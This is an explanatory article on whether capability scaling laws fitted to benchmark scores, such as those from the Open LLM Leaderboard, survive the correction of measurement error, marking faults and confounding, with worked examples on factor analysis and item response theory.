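# Scaling Laws for De-noised General Capability: Do Trends with Model Size and Compute Survive the Removal of Measurement Artefacts?

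## What is a capability scaling law, and where do its data come from?

A scaling law for language models is a fitted relation between a model's size, or the amount of computation used to train it, and how well it performs. The early laws, from 2020 and 2022, described a model's error in predicting text. A capability scaling law describes abilities that people care about more, such as how well the model answers questions, solves mathematics problems or follows instructions. Researchers often fit these laws to scores from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by their results on a common set of tests. Forecasters extend the fitted lines to predict the performance of models that nobody has built yet.

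Larger models tend to score higher on these leaderboards, but some of that rise could have causes other than capability. For example, the groups that can afford large models may also have better training data or may tune their models for a particular test, and the tests themselves contain bad questions and marking errors. The fitted line will be too steep if such influences raise the scores of large models more than those of small ones, and too shallow if they do the opposite.

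### Laws for prediction loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size usually means how many parameters it has. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated it at about six operations per parameter per training token, with two used to make the prediction and about four to work out how each parameter should change. Training compute is therefore $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

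The same team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from a single web collection. They recorded the loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the actual next token. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$, $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$, where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

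Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to size and data together:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The $N$ term is the penalty for a finite network, and the $D$ term is the penalty for finite training. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues implies a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as many tokens, while the 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues implies that both should grow by about 3.2 times. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion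 parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, and by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps shrinks over time. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all models, whatever the amount of training data, and this made training on less data look worse than it should have. Both groups ran controlled experiments in which they chose $N$ and $D$ and kept most other things the same, so differences in loss had few other possible causes. Even so, failing to adjust the schedule to the amount of data was enough to change the conclusion.

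A trend across models from many builders lacks even that protection. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put the difference in terms of model families, meaning models that share a training recipe and come in several sizes (Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for example). Within a family $f$ the standard law is a straight line:

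$$\log(\text{error}) \approx \beta_f \log C + \alpha_f$$

The subscripts give each family its own slope and intercept, because recipes differ widely in how much performance they yield for a given amount of compute. A family usually has only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit, so getting more data points means pooling families. A simple pooled slope then mixes the effect of size within a family with any other differences between the developers of large models and the developers of small ones.

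### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Its score has a ceiling at 100%, and on multiple-choice items it also has a floor, since a model that guesses among four options will get about 25%. A straight line must eventually run through both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, therefore uses an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

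$$\text{score} = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + \exp(-a(\log N - b))}$$

In this formula $c$ is the score from pure guessing, $b$ is the value of $\log N$ at which the score is halfway from floor to ceiling, and $a$ sets how steeply the score rises. Owen used a similar curve in 2024 to predict benchmark scores from scale and found that it did better than a straight line.

The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of test statistics, where it gives the probability that a person of some ability answers one question correctly. To turn it into a scaling law, Kearns replaces ability with $\log N$ and assumes that all questions in a test are equally hard, so that the whole test follows the curve of a single question. Most real tests mix easy and hard questions, but the assumption is probably fairly harmless because the mix mostly stretches the curve out. Replacing ability with model size is a much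 bigger step, because a good fit to the curve shows that size predicts scores but not why.

The shape of the curve alone can mislead anyone who reads slopes off raw scores (leaderboard scores before any statistical correction). For example, a benchmark with four options per question has $c = 0.25$. If $a = 2$ and $b = 10$, with logarithms to base 10, the halfway point is a model with 10 billion parameters. If we define capability as $a(\log N - b)$, the quantity inside the exponential without its minus sign, every tenfold increase in model size adds 2 units of capability.

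| Parameters | Capability | Score | Gain from the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −4 | 26.3% | |
| 1 billion | −2 | 33.9% | 7.6 points |
| 10 billion | 0 | 62.5% | 28.6 points |
| 100 billion | 2 | 91.1% | 28.6 points |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 98.7% | 7.6 points |

The slope is the change in score, or in estimated capability, for a tenfold increase in size or compute. In this example, it is constant for capability but varies almost fourfold for the score. A straight line fitted to the scores of models between 100 million and 1 billion parameters would badly underestimate the gain from the next tenfold increase in size, and one fitted between 1 and 100 billion would predict a score of about 120% at a trillion.

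The difficulty of the test matters just as much. If $b$ rises from 10 to 12, making a much harder test of the same ability, the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds 1.2 points instead of 28.6. So two benchmarks can show very different raw slopes for the same models even if the underlying capability grows at the same rate on both.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Kearns describes the Open LLM Leaderboard as almost certainly the largest public database of language-model evaluations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, ran the leaderboard and tested every model on the same questions with the same software. Version 2 opened in June 2024. Hugging Face's launch post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, explains that the old benchmarks had become too easy, that some models had possibly trained on the test questions or on very similar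 data, and that a few benchmarks contained errors.

The new version used six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes the tasks and lists the number of answer options. The item counts and average results come from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which uses this leaderboard to estimate how capability grows with model size after controlling for other influences on the scores.

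| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Answer options | Items | Average item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow explicit instructions, such as including a given keyword | none (free text) | 531 | 42% |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Solve varied hard tasks in logic, arithmetic, language and world knowledge | 2 to 19 | 5,758 | 49% |
| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest high-school competition problems in the MATH collection | none (free text) | 686 | 12% |
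| GPQA | Answer PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 4 | 1,192 | 30% |
| MuSR | Reason through stories of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | 2 to 5 | 712 | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer exam questions across many subjects | 10 | 11,864 | 34% |

(Hardy and colleagues dropped missing values before counting. Hugging Face puts the full number of MATH Level 5 problems at 1,324.)

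On GPQA, nearly all of the models score on or near the lower bend of the curve, where even a real gain in ability moves the score very little. Guessing gives 25%, and the average score is 30%. In one copy of the leaderboard's table on Hugging Face, GPQA scores range from 21% to 47%. A flat trend in raw GPQA scores is therefore weak evidence that model size does nothing for the skill. MMLU-Pro scores range from 10% to 73%, which leaves far more room for a trend to show.

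Hugging Face partly corrected for guessing by rescaling each score so that the guessing rate became 0 and a perfect result 100. It then averaged the six scores. This rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 0% on a free-text benchmark and 52% on one with two options, while model B gets 10% and 40%. The plain averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. After rescaling, A's 52% becomes 4, and B's 40% becomes 0 because it is worse than guessing, so the averages are 2 for A and 5 for B. The rescaling moves the floor to zero but doesn't remove the bend just above it, so unequal gains like those in the worked example remain.

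The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. Its creators said that models had improved in reasoning and in agentic work (carrying out tasks over many steps), which the six benchmarks did not test. Kearns counted 4,576 models at closure, from 64 architectures and ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Hardy and colleagues worked from a snapshot of 4,287 submissions and dropped six without a valid parameter count, leaving 4,281 models. The item-level records behind the leaderboard contain almost 88 million responses.

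None of today's strongest models is in this dataset. While it was running, the leaderboard accepted only open models, which excluded the leading commercial systems, and no model released after March 2025 could enter. A slope from these data therefore describes open models up to early 2025. Many of the entries are variants that users made by fine-tuning or merging a small number of base models; according to Hugging Face, some went through more than 20 such steps in a row. Hardy and colleagues state that the submissions do not represent language models in general.

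### Capability as a latent variable, and confounding

A model's capability can only be inferred from its scores, and a score can change while the capability stays the same. The old marking program for MATH accepted an answer only in one exact closing sentence, so it rejected many correct answers written in other forms. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-marking all 3,751 models then on the leaderboard with a better program raised MATH scores by 4.66 points on average, almost tripled those of the DeepSeek models, and moved some models up 200 places or more. Social scientists, who can't observe personality traits directly either, treat a trait as a latent variable, a quantity inferred from the pattern of observed results. Kearns applies the idea to mathematics, arguing that if several benchmarks measure one mathematical ability, models that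 do well on one should do well on the others, and these scores should agree more with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. What the scores share is then evidence about the ability, and the quirks of any single test count as error. Factor models apply this reasoning to many benchmarks at once.

A confounder is something that affects scores and also varies with size, so a simple fit attributes its effect to size. A line through Gopher and Chinchilla alone would show MMLU scores falling by more than 11 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, because Chinchilla, the smaller model, was trained on almost five times as much text. We can identify this confounder only because the token counts are public. On the leaderboard, as Hardy and colleagues point out, size varies along with training recipes, data mixtures and compute budgets, and the public records omit much of this information.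 Tuning can also change scores a lot at constant size. When version 2 launched, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B had a rescaled GPQA score of 4.92, compared with 19.67 for the pretrained model it came from. Confounding can also hide some of the effect of size. Hugging Face found that submissions to the first version of the leaderboard shifted from larger models to smaller ones while performance improved. If better training methods caused that improvement, a fit that ignores dates will tend to make the slope too flat.

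## What does measurement error do to a fitted slope?

Random error in benchmark scores makes a fitted slope less certain but doesn't flatten it on average, whereas random error in the size or compute figures does. If the error in the scores rises or falls with model size, it can make the slope steeper or flatter.

Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size, and let $\beta$ be the true slope. The recorded score is

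$$y = \alpha + \beta x + r + e$$

where $e$ is measurement error and $r$ covers everything else that makes models of the same size differ. Assume for now that $r$ has nothing to do with size. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, then gives an expected slope of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, e)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relationship.

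### Random error in the scores

If the error is unrelated to size, the covariance is zero and the expected slope is exactly $\beta$. For example, suppose the sizes of 100 models have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units, with a true slope of 10 points and 5 points of scatter from $r$. Size contributes a variance of $10^2 \times 0.5^2 = 25$ and the scatter adds another 25, so $R^2$, the share of the variance explained by the line, is 0.50. The standard error of the slope is $5/(0.5\sqrt{100}) = 1.0$. Adding random measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 points leaves the expected slope at 10, but $R^2$ falls to 0.33 and the standard error rises to 1.4. A low $R^2$ is therefore not evidence that the true slope is shallow.

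One source of random error is the choice of questions. If a benchmark's $n$ items are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and a model answers a share $p$ of them correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,192 GPQA items and 30% accuracy, this is 1.3 points. The table gives this standard error for the six leaderboard benchmarks, based on the item counts and average scores in Hardy and colleagues. The last two columns show how much uncertainty this error alone would add to a slope, again with a spread of 0.5 in log size.

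| Benchmark | Standard error of one score (points) | Added to the slope's standard error, 5 models | Added, 4,281 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| MuSR | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| GPQA | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| BBH | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

So this kind of noise is a problem for a slope fitted to five sizes of a single model family, but it barely affects one fitted to thousands of models. Even then, it can make a benchmark look uninformative by lowering $R^2$. Suppose the raw GPQA slope is only 2 points per tenfold increase in size, because most models score near the guessing rate. Size then contributes 1 to the variance in scores and item sampling contributes about 1.8, so $R^2$ can't exceed 0.36 even if size determines ability perfectly.

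The figures in the table are probably too low, for three reasons. First, GPQA's creators released it as three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions. These add up to 1,192, the leaderboard's count, so that count probably includes many questions two or three times. With 546 distinct questions, the standard error is closer to 2 points.

Second, the formula assumes that a model's errors on different items are independent once we know its ability. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of items whose answers stayed correlated under every factor model they tried. Even an average leftover correlation of 0.001 across all pairs of 1,192 items would raise the standard error from 1.3 to 2.0 points.

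Third, all the models answered the same questions. An unusually hard sample of questions lowers every score, which moves the line down without tilting it much. But a sample with unusually many questions that only large models can solve tilts the line, and testing more models won't fix that. Hardy and colleagues deal with this by refitting their latent regression on 500 random subsets of the questions.

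### Noise from the training run

Training adds random error too, since two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different scores. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this error using 465 models and 30 benchmarks. They measured it from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save as training proceeds:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the last } n \text{ checkpoints' scores}}{\text{their mean}}$$

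$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}}$$

The signal formula applies to the final scores of different models trained with similar compute. A benchmark is useful for comparing models if the signal is large relative to the noise.

Scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this kind of variation late in a single run can be used to estimate variation between runs. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Across benchmarks, variation between checkpoints correlated closely with both kinds of variation between runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86).

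They then fitted scaling laws to small models and used them to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Across the 30 benchmarks, prediction error, as a percentage of the actual score, tended to be larger where the 13-billion-parameter model's own score was noisier (correlation 0.65). Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because even a perfect law can't predict random variation in the score. The correlation also leaves more than half of the variation in prediction error unexplained, so noise is not the only reason the predictions are wrong.

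Heineman and colleagues tested three ways to improve benchmarks. (In the conference abstract of *Signal and Noise* they count four, but the paper and their slides describe three.)

- **Dropping noisy subtasks.** MMLU consists of 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 with the best signal-to-noise ratios gave a better ratio than the full test and reduced the noise around the 13-billion-parameter model's score.
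- **Averaging checkpoints.** Using the average of each small model's last few checkpoints, instead of the final one alone, cut the prediction error for the 30-task average from 1.03% to 0.86%. The error fell on 20 of the 30 tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but on the coding test HumanEval it rose from 7.7% to 8.9%.
- **Changing the metric.** Bits-per-byte measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Replacing accuracy and similar pass-or-fail scores with bits-per-byte cut the error for the 30-task average from 2.3% to 0.4%, and lowered it on 73% of the benchmarks. On the coding test MBPP it fell from 23.6% to 1.0%, but on the reading test SQuAD it rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

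The checkpoint result is the clearest evidence about random error, because averaging reduces the noise and changes little else. The gain is modest overall but large on a few noisy tasks, about what the theory predicts for fits with few models.

The metric result is harder to interpret. A 0.4% error in bits-per-byte and a 2.3% error in accuracy are errors in different quantities, so a forecaster who wants to know how many problems a model will solve still has to convert bits-per-byte into accuracy. Bits-per-byte also captures progress in small models that can't yet solve any of the problems, so some of the gain probably comes from avoiding the floor in accuracy rather than from reducing noise. The checkpoint and metric figures come from experiments with different set-ups, so the two improvements can't be added together.

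### Random error in size or compute

Now suppose the scores are fine but the analyst has a noisy estimate of $x$. Call the estimate $w = x + u$, where $u$ is random and unrelated to both the true size and the score. The covariance with the score is still $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$, but the estimates are more spread out than the true values, so the fitted slope becomes

$$\beta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

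Error in the horizontal variable spreads the points sideways but not upwards, which flattens the fitted line. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the error has one of 0.3, both in log10 units, the true slope is multiplied by $0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) \approx 0.74$. A true slope of 10 points would look like 7.4, and adding more models wouldn't correct this. An error of 0.3 corresponds to being wrong by a factor of two, which is not extreme.

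A given error reduces the slope more when the models cover a narrower range. The same factor-of-two error would halve the slope if the true sizes had a spread of 0.3, but would cut it by just 8% if they had a spread of 1.0. So two analysts with equally good compute estimates could get different slopes because one studied a narrower range of models.

For open models this is mostly a problem for training compute, because developers usually publish parameter counts but often not the number of training tokens. An analyst who knows the variance of the error can undo the shrinkage by dividing the fitted slope by the factor. But the formula only holds if the errors are unrelated to the true values. If the analyst instead gives every model in a group the group's average compute, and the true values scatter around that average, the slope shrinks little or not at all.

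Noise in benchmark scores also flattens the fitted slope when the scores are the predictor. For example, if a forecaster uses scores on an old test to predict scores on a new one, noise in the old scores will make the fitted line too shallow.

### Errors that vary with size

If the measurement error is correlated with size, the extra term $\mathrm{Cov}(x, e)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is no longer zero. It equals the slope we would get by fitting the error against size. Marking errors can easily cause this correlation. Suppose one model truly solves 20% of the problems and a model ten times larger solves 40%, but the marking program rejects some correct answers because of their format.

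| Correct answers rejected, small model | Correct answers rejected, large model | Recorded scores | Recorded slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 and 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 20% | 16 and 32 | 16 |
| 30% | 10% | 14 and 36 | 22 |
| 10% | 30% | 18 and 28 | 10 |

A marking program that wrongly rejects the same share of correct answers from both models still flattens the slope, because the larger model has more correct answers and so loses more points. Only an error that lowers every model's score by the same number of points would leave the slope unchanged. Adding more models narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. Differences in who builds and tunes large models also bias the slope, and the same formula gives the size of that bias when those differences replace the marking error.

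Wrong answer keys also hit better models harder. Suppose a share $f$ of four-option questions has a wrong key, and a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of all the questions and guesses on the rest. On sound questions it scores $k + 0.25(1-k)$. On questions with a wrong key it earns nothing for what it knows and $0.25(1-k)$ from guesses. Its expected score is

$$0.25 + (0.75 - f)\,k$$

With no wrong answer keys, the score rises by 0.75 points for each extra percentage point of knowledge. If 5% of the keys are wrong, it rises by 0.70 points, so the slope is about 7% smaller. On a free-text benchmark, where lucky guesses are rare, the proportional reduction in slope is roughly $f$, the share of wrong keys.

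Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, searched nine benchmarks for such items. None of the nine is on the Open LLM Leaderboard, though four are parts of MMLU, the test that MMLU-Pro extends. Models are usually summarised by their average score. If that average captures everything relevant about a model, all the items must measure a single ability, and models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other item right. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern. Truong and colleagues ranked items by their average correlation with the rest of the benchmark and had reviewers, mostly specialists in the subject, check the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark.

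In the worst benchmark, 84% of those 50 items had real flaws. The reviewers saw only the most suspicious items, so this figure measures how well the search worked and is a poor estimate of how many items are bad overall. GSM8K is a better guide. An earlier review found 88 invalid questions among 997, counting only ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. If no model could get credit for any of those 88 questions, they would flatten the slope by about 9%.

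Marking faults were far more common. When Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and some 28 of those had marking problems. In one case the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. Marking errors of this kind depend on how a developer's models format their answers, so they don't average out across those models. They will bias the fitted slope if the developer's models are mostly large or mostly small.

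Some flawed items reward misunderstanding. In a slang-heavy prompt from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, "bird" means a woman, and models that took the word literally and wrote a story about birds scored better. Other flaws inflate scores. Many models favour "All of the above" when it is an option, and in several MMLU subjects it is usually correct.

Response patterns alone can't show that an item is faulty. If a benchmark measures several abilities, two good items can correlate negatively, so a person still needs to check any suspicious item. Still, evidence from Heineman and colleagues also suggests a link between faulty questions and noise. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were also among the 20 subjects with the worst signal-to-noise ratios.

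### Loadings and Proposition 2.4

Hardy and colleagues make an argument that seems to contradict the result for random error in the scores. In their Proposition 2.4, they argue that fitting raw benchmark scores against size gives slopes that are "attenuated" in proportion to each benchmark's loading, while fitting the latent ability recovers the true slope. A loading describes how strongly a benchmark responds to a latent variable. They write the score of model $i$ on benchmark $k$ as

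$$\bar{y}_{ik} = \lambda_k \theta_{ik} + e_{ik}$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the ability, $\lambda_k$ is the loading, and the error $e_{ik}$ averages zero at every model size. If ability rises by $\beta_k$ for every tenfold increase in size, the average score rises by $\lambda_k \beta_k$.

That is the whole proof, and the algebra is right. But the error drops out of it immediately, and the slope would be $\lambda_k \beta_k$ even if the scores contained no error at all. The loading is a conversion rate, the number of points that one unit of ability is worth on that benchmark. Take two benchmarks on which ability has a standard deviation of 1 and grows by 1 unit per tenfold increase in size:

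| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Loading (points per unit of ability) | 20 | 5 |
| Raw slope with no measurement error | 20 | 5 |
| Raw slope with random error of 10 points | 20 | 5 |
| Raw slope divided by the loading | 1 | 1 |
| Slope in standard deviations of the score, no error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope in standard deviations of the score, error of 10 points | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The raw slopes differ by a factor of four because the two tests convert ability into points at different rates, not because of noise. If the scores were written as fractions instead of percentages, the loadings would be 0.20 and 0.05, and the raw slopes would be smaller than the latent slope instead of larger. Shrinkage caused by measurement error, such as the factor of 0.74 for noisy compute estimates, does not depend on the units.

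Only the case in the last row can fairly be called "attenuation". Random error inflates the standard deviation of a benchmark's scores, so dividing the scores by that standard deviation before fitting shrinks the slope. Benchmark B then appears to improve half as fast as benchmark A, even though the underlying abilities grow at the same rate. The same problem affects any comparison of standardised slopes or correlations across benchmarks.

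De-noising can therefore still put the benchmarks on a common scale and undo the shrinkage of standardised slopes. It can also straighten some of the bend in raw scores, because Hardy and colleagues model each item with an S-shaped curve. However, their curve runs down to zero with no allowance for guessing, so it is a poor match for a multiple-choice test like GPQA. Their regression also treats the recorded model size as exact, so it can't correct errors in the predictor.

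The biggest gap is the assumption that the error averages zero at every model size, which rules out the marking faults and wrong answer keys that can bias a raw slope. A latent regression can correct for such influences only if it includes a variable that tracks them, such as the type of tuning. Using many benchmarks doesn't guarantee protection either, because a hidden trait can affect items across several of them. Hardy and colleagues give the example of sticking to the required answer format. A factor model could count some of that trait as ability, and the latent slope would then be too steep if larger models follow the format better.

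## How is general capability estimated from many benchmarks?

Researchers use factor models to estimate general capability from what the scores on many benchmarks have in common. Most studies find one large common dimension, which accounts for about half to nine-tenths of the variation in scores, depending on the method and data. The remaining variation is not all noise.

### Principal components and factor analysis

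Suppose eight language models take three benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| 3 | 52 | 64 | 48 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 64 |
| 5 | 48 | 48 | 36 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 52 |
| 7 | 36 | 48 | 52 |
| 8 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Scores on each benchmark have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Maths and coding scores correlate at 0.64, and trivia scores correlate at 0.48 with each of them.

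Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by rescaling every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are 0.60 for maths, 0.60 for coding and 0.54 for trivia. This sum, the first principal component, has a variance of 2.07, which is 69% of the three rescaled benchmarks' total variance of 3. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and the third captures the rest. Together the three components reproduce the table exactly, so PCA has no separate term for measurement error.

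Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With one common factor, the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $k$ is

$$z_{ik} = \lambda_k f_i + u_{ik}$$

where $f_i$ is the model's level on the common factor, $\lambda_k$ is the benchmark's loading, and $u_{ik}$ is a part unique to that benchmark. The unique parts don't correlate with each other or with the factor. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. That is enough to solve for the loadings:

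$$\lambda_{\text{maths}}^2 = \frac{r_{\text{maths,coding}} \times r_{\text{maths,trivia}}}{r_{\text{coding,trivia}}} = \frac{0.64 \times 0.48}{0.48} = 0.64$$

The loadings are 0.8 for maths, 0.8 for coding and 0.6 for trivia. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. The shares are therefore 64%, 64% and 36%, or 55% on average.

For the same table, the first component from PCA explains 69% of the variance, and the common factor from factor analysis explains 55%. The 14-point difference is variance specific to single benchmarks, which the first component includes because PCA maximises total variance, whether shared or not. If the three benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would still explain 33% of the variance, while the common factor would explain none.

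The choice between PCA and factor analysis can also change a ranking. PCA gives trivia 90% as much weight as maths. The usual formula for estimating a model's factor level gives it only 42% as much, because most of the variance in trivia is unique to trivia. Model 4 therefore ranks above model 2 on the first component but below it on the factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both use factor analysis because it separates shared variance from the rest.

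Both methods need a rule for how many dimensions to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps components with a variance above 1, which is the variance of a single benchmark. Parallel analysis keeps components with more variance than those of random data with the same number of rows and columns. These and other rules often give different numbers of dimensions. According to Zhu, earlier studies of language models found anywhere from one to eight factors, partly because they used different rules.

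### Item response theory and the bifactor model

The unique part of a benchmark score mixes random error with real skill that only that benchmark tests. We can't separate the two with one score per benchmark, but we can with answers to individual questions, because a skill specific to the benchmark should affect many of its questions and random error should not.

Item response theory models those answers directly. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

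$$\Pr(y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a_j\theta_i - b_j))}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Discrimination does the same job as a loading. This is the curve that Kearns turned into a scaling law by replacing ability with the logarithm of model size, except that it has no floor for guessing.

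The bifactor model gives each item two abilities to depend on:

$$\Pr(y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a_{j0}\,g_i + a_{jk}\,s_{ik} - b_j))}$$

Here $g_i$ is the general factor, which affects every item on every benchmark, and $s_{ik}$ is a specific factor that affects only the items on benchmark $k$. For example, if an item has a general discrimination of 1.5, a specific discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 1, a model with $g = 1$ and $s = 0$ has a 62% chance of answering it correctly. Raising $s$ to 1 increases this to 73%, and raising $g$ to 2 instead increases it to 88%.

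The standard version assumes that the general and specific factors are all uncorrelated. A specific factor therefore measures how far a model is above or below what $g$ predicts. A model can be among the best at GPQA and still have a negative GPQA factor if its results on other benchmarks are even better.

### Early studies

In the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a rule that trades fit against simplicity, they identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and they concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic".

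The factors correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them. The 33% isn't evidence against a general factor, because the method's rotation spreads the shared variance among the factors. The best argument for keeping the factors separate is that models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning (correlation 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50), which a single overall score would hide.

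However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a factor model reproduces the observed correlations than a baseline in which nothing correlates. A perfect fit scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The three-factor solution scored 0.70, although a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same grouping.

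A much larger sample pointed towards one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance (the average squared loading, which was 55% in the example). Results were very similar when they removed near-copies less strictly, leaving 1,599 or 2,415 models.

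Ilić and Gignac got that figure from a model whose form they chose after seeing the data. They had planned a hierarchy in which a general factor drives four narrower abilities, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but that model fitted poorly. They then tried a bifactor model with a general factor, one factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. This model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.984.

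Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow selection could inflate the general factor. They also think test length partly explains why the tests correlate more strongly in models than in people. Random error weakens correlations, longer tests have less of it, and half of the tests had more than 500 questions. The other six, with about 50 questions or fewer, had an average correlation of 0.63, which fits this explanation but is still above the human range.

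### Frontier models and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that estimates a single capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It assumes that capability has one dimension. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, runs PCA on the underlying scores to see how much that assumption leaves out. It covers frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

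Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the best result where a model had several reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing, so it filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The first component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even. They ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, to 0.19 for the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A model therefore gets a high score on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

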